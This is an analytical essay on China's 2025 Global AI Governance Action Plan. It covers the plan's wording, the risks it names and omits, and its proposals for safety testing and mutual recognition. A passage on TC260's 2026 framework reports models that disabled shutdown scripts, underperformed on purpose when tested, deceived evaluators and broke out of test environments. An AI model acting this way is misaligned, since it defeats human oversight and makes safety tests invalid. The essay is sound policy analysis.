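# Risk, safety and restraint in China's 2025 Global AI Governance Action Plan

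## What the Action Plan is, who issued it and what it binds anyone to do

The Global AI Governance Action Plan (人工智能全球治理行动计划) is a 13-point policy document on how countries should develop and govern artificial intelligence. The annual World AI Conference (WAIC) in Shanghai published it on 26 July 2025 together with its High-Level Meeting on Global AI Governance, a gathering of ministers and foreign officials. Its subjects include data centres, farming, energy use, technical standards, safety testing and the role of the United Nations. The plan is neither a treaty nor a law, and the published text has no signatures.

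The Action Plan follows the Global AI Governance Initiative, a set of 11 proposals that China's president, Xi Jinping, put forward in October 2023. The Shanghai conference of July 2024 produced the similarly worded *Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance* (Shanghai Foreign Affairs Office, 2024). Chinese officials present the 2025 plan as the step from principle to practice. In *Remarks by H.E. Ma Zhaoxu Deputy Minister of Foreign Affairs* (2025), Ma told the high-level meeting that the plan would turn international consensus into "concrete actions".

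The Action Plan does not legally oblige anyone to do anything. But governments sometimes act on non-binding texts, so it still matters how much action the plan calls for, from whom, and in what words.

### Thirteen items, one of them on safety

The official English version of the *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025) opens with a preamble on the "unprecedented" opportunities and risks of AI. The preamble also sets out six principles: AI for good and in the service of humanity, respect for national sovereignty, alignment with development goals, safety and controllability, fairness and inclusiveness, and open cooperation. In *A new paradigm*, the Fudan University researcher Liu (2025) treats the development principle as the central one. The plan's 13 items support this reading, since the first four are all about building AI and spreading its use.

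| Item | Subject | What it contains on risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Seizing the opportunities of AI | Nothing |
| 2 | Innovation | Nothing |
| 3 | Use of AI across industries | Nothing |
| 4 | Digital infrastructure | Nothing |
| 5 | Open ecosystem | Safety guidelines for open-source communities |
| 6 | Supply of data | Privacy, data security, bias |
| 7 | Energy and environment | Environmental costs only |
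| 8 | Standards and norms | Security standards, algorithmic bias |
| 9 | Use by the public sector | Regular safety assessment of public systems |
| 10 | Governance of AI safety | The whole item |
| 11 | The UN's Global Digital Compact | UN discussion of "safe" development, among other aims |
| 12 | Help for developing countries | Mutual recognition of safety assessments |
| 13 | Participation of companies and researchers | Safety cooperation between companies |

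Item 10, which covers safety, is the longest of the plan's thirteen items, at about 160 of roughly 1,500 words in English. Elsewhere, safety gets a clause or two at most.

The plan has no separate provision for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, although much of the international argument about AI risk concerns these models. Item 4 calls for more compute worldwide, meaning the computing power needed to train or run AI. Item 5 covers open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone may download, run and alter, under the broader and looser term "open source".

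### Who issued it

The preamble reads "We hereby put forward" the plan, but no later line identifies the "we". The issuing body matters a good deal in China because a document from the State Council (the cabinet) or a ministry comes with officials who have to answer for it. The Action Plan was issued in the name of a conference and a meeting that were over within three days. It has no implementing body, deadline or budget.

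Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organization that ran its own forum at the conference, assessed the plan within days. Its *Special Edition* (2025) describes the plan as a strong signal of support for joint testing and emergency protocols, but says its practical effect is uncertain because the central government did not issue it directly and nobody had publicly taken charge of carrying it out.

Government departments had a more explicit role in two of China's 2026 AI plans than in the 2025 plan. Xinhua's *China issues action plan on AI cooperation, development* (2026) reports that the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, issued the cooperation plan jointly with other government departments. For the ethics plan, Xinhua's *China releases action plan on international AI ethics governance* (2026) credits the industry ministry and "relevant parties" with "joint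 guidance", which is less than authorship.

Chinese commentary suggests that other governments helped to write the plan. Ma thanked "all countries" for their contributions to its "adoption", and Liu calls it "jointly initiated by China and global partners". Liang (2025), a Tsinghua University professor, writes in *Solidarity, inclusiveness and a future for all*, a column for the state news agency Xinhua, that China released it jointly "with its international partners". None of the three identifies a partner. WIPO's *Global Solidarity in the AI Era*, a notice from the UN's intellectual property agency, reports that representatives of more than 40 countries and international organizations attended the high-level meeting, which China's science minister chaired, and lists the plan among the outcomes. Concordia AI, however, found that the ministers' meeting had produced no immediate outputs.

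China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs described the plan more carefully than the columnists did. When a television reporter asked about a plan that the conference had "adopted", spokesperson Guo Jiakun replied that a plan "was released", that it draws on other countries' experience, and that it offers "China's wisdom and contribution" (*Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on July 29, 2025*, 2025). Digital Policy Alert's *Government announced Action Plan on Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an entry in a database of digital regulation, also attributes the plan to China, listing it as an act of the central government with the status "under deliberation". Chinese officials most likely wrote the plan and presented it to the delegations, some of which may have seen drafts. The text is therefore a fair standard for judging China's conduct, but much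 less so for anyone else's.

### How far the government backs it

Premier Li Qiang, who ranks second in the Chinese leadership, opened the conference on the day the plan appeared. He called for a global framework and rules on AI that command broad consensus, Wang and Gong (2025) reported for Xinhua in *Chinese premier calls for early formation of global AI governance framework*. Three days earlier, the White House had issued its own AI action plan. Li warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies, according to Sobhan (2025) in *China calls for global 'consensus' on AI regulation*.

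Guo summarized Premier Li's speech as three suggestions: spread the benefits of AI widely, cooperate more on research and talent, and build common rules. Li also proposed the body that became the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Concordia AI, whose staff were in the hall, heard Li insist that humans must always control AI, and noted that the authorities did not publish his full remarks. Li's presence shows support for the conference and for the general line. Guo lists the plan as a separate outcome from the speech, so Li's authority does not automatically extend to each of the plan's 13 items.

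The plan's publication is firmer evidence. The Foreign Ministry put the full English text on its website before midnight on 26 July, and the newsletter Sinocism translated the Chinese text from the central government's website. *Carta de fecha 30 de julio de 2025 dirigida al Secretario General* (Fu, 2025), the UN's Spanish edition of the covering letter, shows that China's UN ambassador asked the Secretary-General on 30 July to circulate the letter and the plan as a General Assembly document. They became document A/79/980. Fu placed them under agenda item 13, on the follow-up to major UN conferences, and described the plan as a further contribution to carrying out the Global Digital Compact, the agreement on digital technology that UN members reached in 2024.

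A General Assembly document number carries less weight than it appears to, because member states routinely ask the UN to circulate papers this way, without a debate or vote. In 2024, China got the Assembly to adopt by consensus a resolution on helping countries build AI capacity. China did not ask in Fu's letter for the Assembly to adopt the Action Plan.

A year later, Xi left the plan out of a list of China's international contributions on AI, where one might expect to find it. *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (Xi, 2026) lists the UN resolution, a capacity-building plan, a cooperation initiative under the "AI Plus" label and the proposal for WAICO, all since his own 2023 Initiative. At the UN's AI dialogue in Geneva that same month, China's ambassador also cited the 2023 Initiative but not the plan, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs readout, *China's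 Permanent Representative to the United Nations Office at Geneva* (2026).

This is only weak evidence that the plan ranks below the texts that carry Xi's name or a UN vote. Xi's list leaned heavily towards help for developing countries, which alone could explain the gap. Beijing also doesn't seem to have dropped the plan. *Global Artificial Intelligence Governance Trends* (Yao, 2026), a Fudan University study for the 2026 conference, describes all the AI "public goods" that China supplies as centred on it.

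### Anquan, and other places where the two versions part

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both safety (no accidental harm) and security (protection from attack or political threat), so translators into English have to choose between them each time. The word appears twice in the Chinese title of a draft standard for generative AI, which CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, translated as *Cybersecurity Technology*. CSET rendered the first *anquan* as part of "cybersecurity" and the second as "safety".

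The Chinese text of the Action Plan, which the news site Huanqiu carried as *人工智能全球治理行动计划* (2025), contains the word *anquan* 18 times. The official English version translates it as "safe" or "safety" twelve times and as "secure" or "security" six times. Item 8 calls for technical standards for "security", and item 10 calls for better governance of "safety". Both terms translate the same Chinese word, so a standard under item 8 could cover everything in item 10, though an English reader would naturally take them as separate subjects, one about hackers and the other about misbehaving models. The UN's Spanish translation doesn't make this distinction, because Spanish also has a single word for both, *seguridad*.

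China's domestic rules use the word *anquan* broadly. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) examines standards for generative AI that the country's internet regulator released in March 2025. Developers must guard against 31 *anquan* risks, and the list begins with violations of "core socialist values", such as undermining national unity. Some of the other risks would be familiar to safety teams in any country. China Media Project therefore warns against assuming that Chinese and Western experts mean the same thing by AI safety.

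The warning is sound, but the standards govern services inside China, and a foreign government that adopted item 10 would not also be adopting the list of 31 risks. The narrower practical lesson is that where the plan mentions "safety assessment", a reader has to ask what the assessment would test for.

The two versions also differ in the preamble. The English describes AI as "an international public good that benefits humanity", while the Chinese says that AI *can also be* one (也可以是), which is how Sinocism translates it. The more cautious Chinese wording matches Xi's in April 2025, when, according to CGTN's *Analyst* (2025), he said AI "can serve as" a global public good. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #20* traces the government's first use of the phrase for AI to a Politburo readout that month.

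The wording matters because the two claims support different arguments. If AI already is a public good, a country that restricts access to chips or models is withholding something that belongs to everyone. If AI only can be one, governments still have to make it one, and may reasonably argue about the terms. The stronger claim is hard to attribute to a later translator's mistake, because China submitted it in its own name and the UN document lists both Chinese and English as original languages of the plan.

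The last difference is grammatical and affects nearly every item. Most of the Chinese sentences have no subject, only verbs and objects (explore tiered management, establish a testing system), which is normal in Chinese policy documents. English needs a subject, so the translators repeatedly added "We need to". This makes the plan sound like a group of governments acknowledging their duties to one another, whereas the Chinese reads more like a list of tasks assigned to no one in particular.

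### Six questions to ask of a provision

Guo called the 13 items "feasible actions". Whether an item amounts to an action at all is something one can check, by asking:

1. Who must act? It could be a ministry, a class of companies or a group of countries, or just "all parties".
2. What must they do, and could an observer tell whether they had done it?
3. How strong is the verb? "Explore" (探索) requires only that someone look into a matter. "Promote" (推动, 推进 or 促进) requires effort. "Build" (建立 or 构建) requires a result.
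4. What triggers the duty? A date would do, or a size of model, a test result or an accident.
5. Who checks?
6. What follows a breach?

These questions are separate from legal force, since a voluntary pledge can answer most of them and a binding treaty can be too vague to answer any. Chinese officials also write precise rules. Under the domestic standards that China Media Project describes, a developer must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and update it at least once a month, and no company may legally launch a model until it has filed it with the regulator. These rules specify who must do what, when they must do it and who checks, and a developer that doesn't comply cannot lawfully offer its product.

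The Chinese text of the Action Plan does not use "must" (必须), "may not" (不得) or "prohibit" (禁止). It uses the plain "should" (应) once, in item 9, where public bodies should lead in using and governing AI. However, the Action Plan grades its verbs by firmness. One sentence in item 10 uses "explore" for sorting AI by risk, "build" for a testing system and "promote" for information sharing.

Item 7, on energy and the environment, is a useful example because AI's heavy electricity use is not in dispute and little in the item is politically sensitive. The Action Plan "advocates" sustainable AI, "supports" designs that save resources and "encourages" dialogue on saving energy. It also calls for green computing methods, such as low-power chips and efficient algorithms, and for using AI to address climate change and protect biodiversity. The item's only fairly concrete proposal is to "jointly establish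 AI energy and water efficiency standards".

The English text uses "we" as the subject and the Chinese has no subject, which leaves the "all parties" of the preamble to act. That covers every government and company in the world without singling out any. Most of what they must do is too vague to check, because almost any government could claim to support efficient algorithms. The standards are the exception, since "establish" (制定) requires a result and anyone can check whether a joint standard for water use in data centres exists. The missing subject still causes trouble here, as the UN's Spanish version has *establecemos conjuntamente*, "we jointly establish", which reads as though the work were already under way.

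Item 7 sets no date or level of electricity or water use that would trigger action. It gives no task to the international standards bodies mentioned in item 8, and it makes no one else responsible for collecting figures. A country that let its data centres drain a river would break no rule in the plan, and other countries would have no grounds in the plan for a complaint.

A binding version could require every operator of a data centre above 100 megawatts to report its yearly electricity and water use to the International Telecommunication Union. The union would publish the figures, and governments would buy no computing services from operators that failed to report. Such a provision would fit in two or three lines and answer each of the six questions. But it would have needed the agreement of other governments, which a conference does not need to publish a text on its opening day.

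## Which risks the plan names and which it leaves out

The Action Plan's preamble mentions "unprecedented" risks but gives no examples. Specific harms are scattered across the 13 items that follow, mostly as conditions on proposals for growth. Item 6, for instance, calls on countries to pool their data and "at the same time" to protect privacy.

The plan mentions data harms most often. Item 9 calls for strict enforcement of privacy rules in public services, and item 10 extends data security to collecting training data and building models. Item 9 also calls for respect for patents and software copyright. The plan also covers bias (items 6 and 8), environmental harm (item 7), and the gap between countries that have AI and countries that don't (items 4, 11 and 12). Item 12 also calls for special attention to the digital rights of women and children.

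Item 10, the safety item, is vaguer than these. It covers "misuse and abuse" and "AI safety risks and threats" but doesn't specify who might misuse AI, for what purpose, or where the threats come from. It also calls for more interpretability, the ability to work out why a model produced a given output. That implies a worry about models nobody understands, but the item doesn't describe what such a model might do.

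The plan does not mention loss of control, meaning AI that people can no longer direct, correct or stop. It also does not mention models that deceive their testers; AI help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons; military use; or AI that improves itself. It leaves out cyberattacks, lost jobs and, more surprisingly for a Chinese government text, terrorism and disinformation.

The word "controllability" appears twice, both times in the preamble, and none of the 13 items addresses it. The phrase "human control" does not appear. Controllability doesn't necessarily mean human control, because the Chinese word for "controllable", *kekong* (可控), has a broad meaning. In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, a forum of China specialists on the July 2026 conference, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies says that "control" can refer to political control,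 cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. In the Chinese preamble, "controllability" also applies to AI's *development*, whereas in the official English it applies to AI itself. These are different requirements, since an industry whose development is tightly controlled can still produce a system that nobody can stop.

### What the 2023 and 2024 texts had included

In November 2025, the Government of China sent *Contribution by China* (2025) to a UN commission on science and technology. The document reprints Xi's 2023 Initiative, the 2024 Shanghai Declaration and the Action Plan, which makes them easy to compare. The plan is the longest of the three, so its omissions are not due to a lack of space.

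| Risk | 2023 Initiative | 2024 Declaration | 2025 Action Plan | Change by 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI escaping human control | AI "always remains under human control" | "Human decision-making and supervision" | "Controllability" | Weaker |
| Malicious use | By terrorists, extremists and organized crime | By the same groups | "Misuse and abuse" by nobody in particular | Weaker |
| Disinformation, manipulation of opinion | Opposes both | Promises joint action against both | Nothing | Gone |
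| Military use | "Prudent and responsible attitude" | Nothing | Nothing | Gone since 2024 |
| Hacking and malware | Nothing | Promises prevention | Unspecified "threats" | Weaker |
| Lost jobs | Nothing | Promises to watch and mitigate | Nothing | Gone |
| Privacy and data security | Laws and rules | Data protection rules | Also training data and model building | More specific |
| Bias | "Avoid", with a list of affected groups | Opposes discriminatory training | "Eliminate", with no list | About equal |
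| Gap between countries | Equal rights, aid | Fair distribution of infrastructure | Most of three items | Stronger |
| AI's own energy and water use | Nothing | Nothing | A whole item | New |
| Deception, weapons of mass destruction, self-improvement | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | None |

The wording on human control weakened in two steps. The 2023 Initiative asked developers to "ensure that AI always remains under human control". The 2024 Declaration promised to use AI against AI's own risks "on the basis of human decision-making and supervision", which still puts humans in charge, but only of that one use. The 2025 plan has no equivalent of either phrase.

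The change on malicious use is easier to see in Chinese, which has three similar words for bad uses of AI. *Wuyong* (误用) means using it wrongly, *lanyong* (滥用) means using it improperly or to excess, and *eyong* (恶用) means using it with intent to harm. The Initiative included *lanyong* and *eyong*, and the Declaration included all three. The Action Plan includes only *wuyong* and *lanyong*, so it lacks the word that most clearly fits a terrorist who asks a model for help with a weapon.

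Most of the risks dropped after 2023 involved someone who could be blamed. The Plan omits the Initiative's references to terrorists, criminals, armies and states that meddle in public opinion abroad. The Initiative also attacked "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures", clearly a reference to American export controls, but the Plan expresses only a wish to "reduce and remove technology barriers". The remaining harms come from careless growth, such as data leaks, heavy water use by data centres and countries being left behind. The drafters seem to have wanted a text that no government attending the conference would have a reason to dispute. That doesn't explain why they dropped "human control", however, since hardly any government would object to it.

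The plan does not mention deception by models, weapons of mass destruction or self-improving AI. The two earlier texts did not mention them either, and China had never included them in its general diplomatic statements on AI governance, so their omission from the plan is not a retreat.

### TC260's longer list

Another series of Chinese documents already contained a much fuller catalogue of AI risks. TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity, has published an AI Safety Governance Framework every September since 2024. The framework is not binding, but the Carnegie Endowment (2025) considers it useful evidence of how China's AI policy community thinks about risk, and a possible preview of technical standards. The internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, guides the work. According to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle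 Emerging AI Risks*, the yearly updates let the regulator keep its influence without rushing out new binding rules.

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) appeared ten months before the Action Plan and covers both weapons and loss of control. It warns that AI could greatly reduce the skill "non-experts" need to design, make and use nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles. It recommends that developers keep sensitive data on such weapons out of their training sets, and calls for better ways to trace how AI systems are ultimately used.

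Loss of control comes last in the framework's list of risks, among the "ethical risks", and is described as a future risk. The concern is that AI might come to acquire outside resources by itself, copy itself, become self-aware, seek power and try to "seize control from humans". A table at the end of the framework matches every risk to technical countermeasures, but the only entry for uncontrollable AI is that AI in key sectors should have efficient "emergency management and control measures". Those might help in a hospital, but they would do little about a model that copies itself to servers abroad.

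Version 1.0 also calls for grading AI systems by their features, functions and uses, and for registering those whose computing and reasoning capacities reach "a certain threshold". It does not set out the grades or give a figure for the threshold.

Item 10 of the Action Plan very probably draws on this framework. Both texts call for sorting AI by type and risk, for secure development standards, and for a "traceability management" system for AI services. They also share an awkward English phrase, "emergency response of AI safety risks and threats". Item 10 nearly summarizes the framework's governance measures, but it leaves out the chapter on the risks that those measures address. The drafters therefore very likely knew that a Chinese standards body had listed both weapons misuse and loss of control. They chose to omit these risks, though perhaps only because they had chosen to write about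 measures rather than dangers.

TC260 released version 2.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework on 15 September 2025, seven weeks after the plan. The preface attributes the update to breakthroughs "beyond expectation", including high-performance reasoning models, according to Jiang's China Daily report *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (2025). The new version kept the warning about weapons and made preventing loss of control one of its governing principles. It also added "derivative" risks, such as risks to employment and ethics, according to the law scholar Wen Yuheng in a television interview in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026). *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, a notice from SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, lists new principles for grading risk among the main changes.

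### Xi Jinping's "loss of control"

Xi spoke at the World AI Conference for the first time on 17 July 2026. He asked for measures "to forestall loss of control" and said that AI must remain "always under human control", close to the wording of his 2023 Initiative. He also called for action against "malicious use", which the Action Plan had left out. In the same passage he criticised other countries' restrictions on AI as "overstretching the national security concept".

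According to Arcesati, this is Xi's first known mention of loss of control (失控) as a risk specific to AI. He had raised it with the Politburo, the party's top 24 officials, in January 2026, but while discussing future technologies in general.

Arcesati nevertheless doubts that Xi means what AI safety researchers mean. They are usually concerned with alignment, the problem of making an AI system's goals match what people intend. An essay published in a party theory journal the day before the speech seemed to use "human control" more broadly, to include preserving human judgement and power. On that reading, a society that hands its decisions to AI has lost control even if the AI does what people intend. Arcesati sees one sign to the contrary in Xi's call for attention to "inherent and secondary risks", since "inherent" risks could include flaws in the design of the models themselves.

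The Chinese term for loss of control, *shikong* (失控), is broad enough to allow this doubt. *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), a report from CISS, a security studies centre at Tsinghua University, found no established definition of the term for AI in Chinese literature. It therefore uses the general meaning, in which either a thing no longer works according to set rules or human wishes, or people lose the ability to manage it. A driverless car with a software fault would fit this definition. TC260 used the English phrase in roughly this sense in its first framework, which lists "loss of control caused by improper use or external attacks" among the hazards of self-driving cars and medical diagnosis.

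Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group, another contributor to the DigiChina forum, sees more of a shift. Lu argues that decision makers treated the safety of foundation models (the large general models on which others build) as a distant, low-priority issue while Chinese models lagged behind American ones, and that Beijing has more reason to show it shares international concerns now that Chinese models are close to the frontier. Lu leaves open whether the shift is strategic or opportunistic, and notes that China still places only modest requirements on foundation models.

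TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), released two months after the speech, partly clarifies what the phrase covers. Its principle on preventing loss of control repeats Xi's call for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response almost word for word. The framework then describes how a model trying to finish a task may take system permissions and outside resources without authorization, get around safeguards, deceive its evaluators, hide its real abilities or refuse a user's instructions.

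A box in the text supports this with cases from industry reports. Some models altered or disabled the shutdown script and kept working after users told them to shut down. Others noticed they were in a test and deliberately performed worse, or covered up what they had done. Still others broke out of their isolated test environments and into real outside systems to improve their scores. TC260 says such behaviour raises new problems for people's ability to operate and interrupt AI, and for the validity of safety tests.

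Alignment researchers worry about these behaviours. In 2024, TC260 listed uncontrollable AI as a future ethical risk, but in 2026 it put models that deceive and resist among the "inherent" risks, next to ordinary defects like made-up answers. Escape from human control still appears as a possible "derivative" risk. The preface says that models have begun to show signs of recursive self-improvement, and that people should watch whether the technology's speed and direction will exceed what they can foresee and control. The framework also calls for research into shared rules for "catastrophic" AI risks.

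Arcesati's doubt about the leadership still stands, since a standards committee cannot tell us what Xi had in mind. But TC260 works under the internet regulator, which is unlikely to have let it explain Xi's phrase this way if it thought the explanation was wrong. The regulator apparently held a similar view. Four days before the release, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* published a briefing headlined "China's AI regulator flags loss-of-control and AIxBio risks", where "AIxBio" refers to risks involving both AI and biology.

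Version 3.0 grades risk by where people use a system, how intelligent it is and how widely it is used. Grading by intelligence matters for frontier AI because a system's grade could in principle rise with its abilities alone, before anyone puts it to a sensitive use. *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a report by 央广网, the website of China's national radio, says the new version puts more weight on grading and on matching measures to the grade. Wen notes that the framework remains voluntary, although regulators may use it as a benchmark.

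### Does the silence mean unconcern?

All this came a year or so after the Action Plan, so it does not show what concerned the government in 2025. One could fairly argue that in July 2025 the government did not much care about the missing risks. The phrase "human control" was already in a text that bore Xi's name and would have been easy to repeat. The Action Plan leaves it out, though it mentions the water efficiency of data centres.

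Other Chinese institutions also ranked these dangers low. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* describes a report in which a major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged the risk of losing control of artificial general intelligence but gave it medium-to-low priority because it was unlikely in the near term. The same issue notes that China's arms control white paper warned about AI and chemicals with both civilian and weapons uses, but did not address other AI-driven weapons risks or cyberattacks.

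This outlook lasted well into 2026. By May, an American model, Anthropic's Mythos, had put AI safety "suddenly back on the bilateral agenda" between the United States and China, according to ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*. But Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* reported that people in the Chinese AI industry were still mainly occupied with chip restrictions, model filing, content rules and copyright.

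However, attendees at the conference where the plan was published heard warnings about risks it omits. Concordia AI's *World AI Conference Recap* (2025) reports that Zheng Nanning, a former president of Xi'an Jiaotong University who had briefed the Politburo on AI that April, told the main forum that AI was already showing a capacity for self-improvement. Zheng said that once AI ran its own training, it could "exceed the boundaries of human forecasts and control". Zheng added that a rush to deploy AI might give a company or country a temporary advantage but would probably weaken human oversight.

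The second warning came from Yu Xiaohui, head of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state-affiliated think tank that evaluates models and helps write standards. Yu said that advanced AI could help people misuse chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear materials. Yu was speaking at the conference's first plenary session focused on safety, organized by the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a government-supported coalition that presents itself as China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. On the sidelines of the conference, Chinese and foreign scientists signed a statement, the Shanghai Consensus, warning that future AI may deceive people and escape their control.

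These speeches show that people with access to the leadership knew of the risks and felt free to discuss them in public, at an event the premier had opened. They don't show that the government agreed, because Zheng and Yu spoke as experts and Concordia AI does not report what Zheng told the Politburo.

At Yu's plenary session, CnAISDA released an updated set of voluntary safety commitments for Chinese AI companies. The revised text commits them to "preventing safety and security risks in frontier fields" but doesn't define those risks, and it no longer mentions AI agents or robots, which the 2024 version had named. Even people who worked mainly on AI safety, with a speaker on nuclear and biological misuse on the same programme, produced general wording when they wrote a text for others to sign. Vague language is therefore a poor measure of how much its drafters care.

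There are also signs that China never meant the plan to replace its earlier statements. When it sent the texts to the UN commission in November 2025, it included the 2023 Initiative, with its provisions on human control, terrorists and military restraint. *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), the notice of version 3.0 on Xinhua's website (新华网), describes versions 1.0 and 2.0 of the risk framework as carrying out the Initiative and does not mention the Action Plan. The plan also had a different audience. Concordia AI found that the ministers' meeting in Shanghai dealt mainly with cooperation among developing countries, and that the official summary put little emphasis on risk. A minister whose country has few data centres may well care more about access to AI than about models that resist shutdown.

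The plan's silence on loss of control and weapons misuse more likely reflects low priority than a lack of concern, since a government standards committee had already described both risks in print. Its silence on self-improving AI probably does reflect official thinking in mid-2025, because neither the two diplomatic texts nor the first framework had covered the subject. Military use was already missing from the 2024 Declaration, so its absence a year later is weak evidence about the plan in particular. A foreign government that wants to hold China to its word on human control would do better to cite the 2023 Initiative or Xi's 2026 speech than the Action Plan.

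## Risk grading, safety testing and mutual recognition of results

Three items of the Action Plan call for some form of safety testing. Item 10 proposes sorting AI systems by risk and building a system to test them. Item 9 asks public bodies to assess the AI they use in services such as health care. Item 12 encourages the leading AI countries to build platforms for mutual recognition, under which one country accepts safety test results from another. None of the items specifies which dangers to test for, so that would depend largely on who runs the tests.

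### What the three items ask for

The official English text from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs uses the word "assessment" in items 9, 10 and 12, but the Chinese text on Huanqiu uses a different word in each. Item 9 has *pinggu* (评估), a general word for evaluation. Item 10 begins with *yanpan* (研判), which means studying a situation and reaching a judgement, something an analyst can do without testing a model. It also calls for a "risk testing and evaluation system". Item 12 has *ceping* (测评), which implies tests and measurements. Only the system in item 10 and the platforms in item 12 clearly involve running tests.

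| Question | Item 10, risk grades | Item 10, testing system | Item 9, public services | Item 12, mutual recognition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must act? | Nobody in particular | Nobody in particular | Public bodies | "Leading countries in AI" |
| What must they do? | Look into sorting AI by type and risk | Set up a system for testing risks | Assess the safety of the AI they use | Build platforms for accepting each other's results |
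| How strong is the verb? | Weak ("explore") | Strong ("build") | "Should" in English, a bare verb in Chinese | Weak ("encourage") |
| What triggers the duty? | Nothing | Nothing | The passage of time ("regularly") | Nothing |
| Who checks? | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody |
| What follows a breach? | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |

Item 9 comes closest to a working rule, because it identifies who must act and an outsider could check whether they did. But it does not set how often systems must be assessed, so a hospital could comply by assessing its diagnostic system once every ten years, and could do the assessment itself. The item also covers only AI that public bodies already use, which leaves out everything a developer does before selling a system.

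The duty to "explore" risk grades is easy to meet, and TC260 has arguably met it for China with its series of risk frameworks. Grades matter when stricter rules apply to the higher ones, but the plan attaches no rules to any grade.

None of the plan's clauses requires a model to pass a test before training or release. Item 10 calls for a testing system but doesn't require developers to submit models to it. A company could train a model of any size and release it after it failed every safety test without departing from the plan. China requires more of its own companies, which have to file public AI services with the regulator before launch.

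The plan lists mutual recognition in its item on helping developing countries, as the third of six kinds of aid, which also include training courses and trade events for the AI industry. This placement affects what "mutual" can mean, because a country without its own testing laboratories has no results to exchange and would in practice be accepting results from China or another AI power. That could still be useful, since a small country's health ministry can hardly test a frontier model by itself. But the country would also be adopting the tester's idea of *anquan*, including whatever political content the tester counts as unsafe.

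### What mutual recognition would require

Governments already accept each other's safety tests for many manufactured goods, but to do the same for AI models, they would first need a shared list of hazards. Lists from two state-backed Chinese institutions barely overlap. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reports that a research centre under China's industry ministry began building a safety benchmark in July 2026. The benchmark will score models on content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy protection and trustworthiness. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) instead covers cyberattacks, biological and chemical dangers, manipulation, deception, uncontrolled AI research, self-copying and collusion between AI agents. A model's good result on one list would therefore be weak evidence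 of how it would do on the other.

The countries would also need comparable test sets, with the same scoring rules. Shanghai AI Lab's scoring shows why this is harder than it sounds. To rank models by general ability, the lab rescales each raw score with the formula

(score − lowest score) ÷ (highest score − lowest score),

where the lowest and highest come from the models in the study. On GAIA, a test of everyday assistant tasks that take several steps, DeepSeek-R1 scored 50.3. The lowest score was 4.9 and the highest 61.2, which gives DeepSeek-R1 a rescaled score of 0.81. If the lab added a model that scored 90, DeepSeek-R1 would drop to 0.53 without having changed a single answer. This is a reasonable way to rank models within one study, but another country couldn't use the number as a pass or a fail.

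A second problem is that governments have to share test sets with each other while keeping them hidden from developers. If the questions leak into a model's training data, the model may score well from memory.

Finding common testing software is less of an obstacle. Shanghai AI Lab ran its tests of AI agents with Inspect, a free tool from the UK government's AI safety institute, and needed no agreement between the Chinese and UK governments.

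Someone would then have to accredit the testers by vouching for their competence and independence. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), a set of observations from that year's Shanghai conference, identifies a conflict of interest for Shanghai AI Lab, China's most obvious candidate. Paul Triolo, a China technology analyst, considers the lab perhaps the country's most technically capable evaluator, partly because it trains large models itself, but this also means it would be grading its competitors.

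The fourth requirement is access to the model. Triolo argues that serious evaluation takes much more than typing questions into a public service. For example, testers need saved versions of the model from different stages of training and records of its internal activity. He finds little public evidence that Shanghai AI Lab has legal authority to demand models from Alibaba, Tencent or DeepSeek before release.

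The American government has obtained early access at least once without a general law requiring it. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #77*, report that OpenAI first limited its GPT-5.6 model to "trusted partners" at the government's request, to allow time to assess its capabilities. Any tester can get access to an open-weight model by downloading it, but a tester who has to wait for the public release gets results only after everyone else has the model too.

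Finally, the countries would need rules for disputed results, because vague thresholds will cause disputes. Many companies promise extra safeguards if a model gives "meaningful uplift" to someone making a biological weapon. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, finds that such phrases identify a real concern but lack the numbers needed to enforce them consistently.

### One model, two results

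Two careful testers can disagree about a model even when they use the same numerical threshold. Suppose countries A and B test the same model on the same 100 tasks. In each task, the model must find the error in a dangerous laboratory procedure. The countries have agreed that a model that solves 50 or more tasks needs stricter safeguards. The model has a 20% chance of success on each attempt at a task.

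Country A gives the model one attempt at each task. It solves about 20, well under the threshold, and A certifies it. Country B gives the model five attempts and counts a task as solved if any of them succeeds. The chance of failing all five is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, so the model solves about 67 tasks and B refuses to certify it.

Neither country made a mistake. A measured how much help a casual user would get, while B measured what a persistent user could extract if they knew enough to recognize the right answer among four wrong ones. Testers differ in this way in practice. Shanghai AI Lab used both methods in the same study, scoring models on a single attempt in a programming contest and on the best of five attempts in the GAIA tasks.

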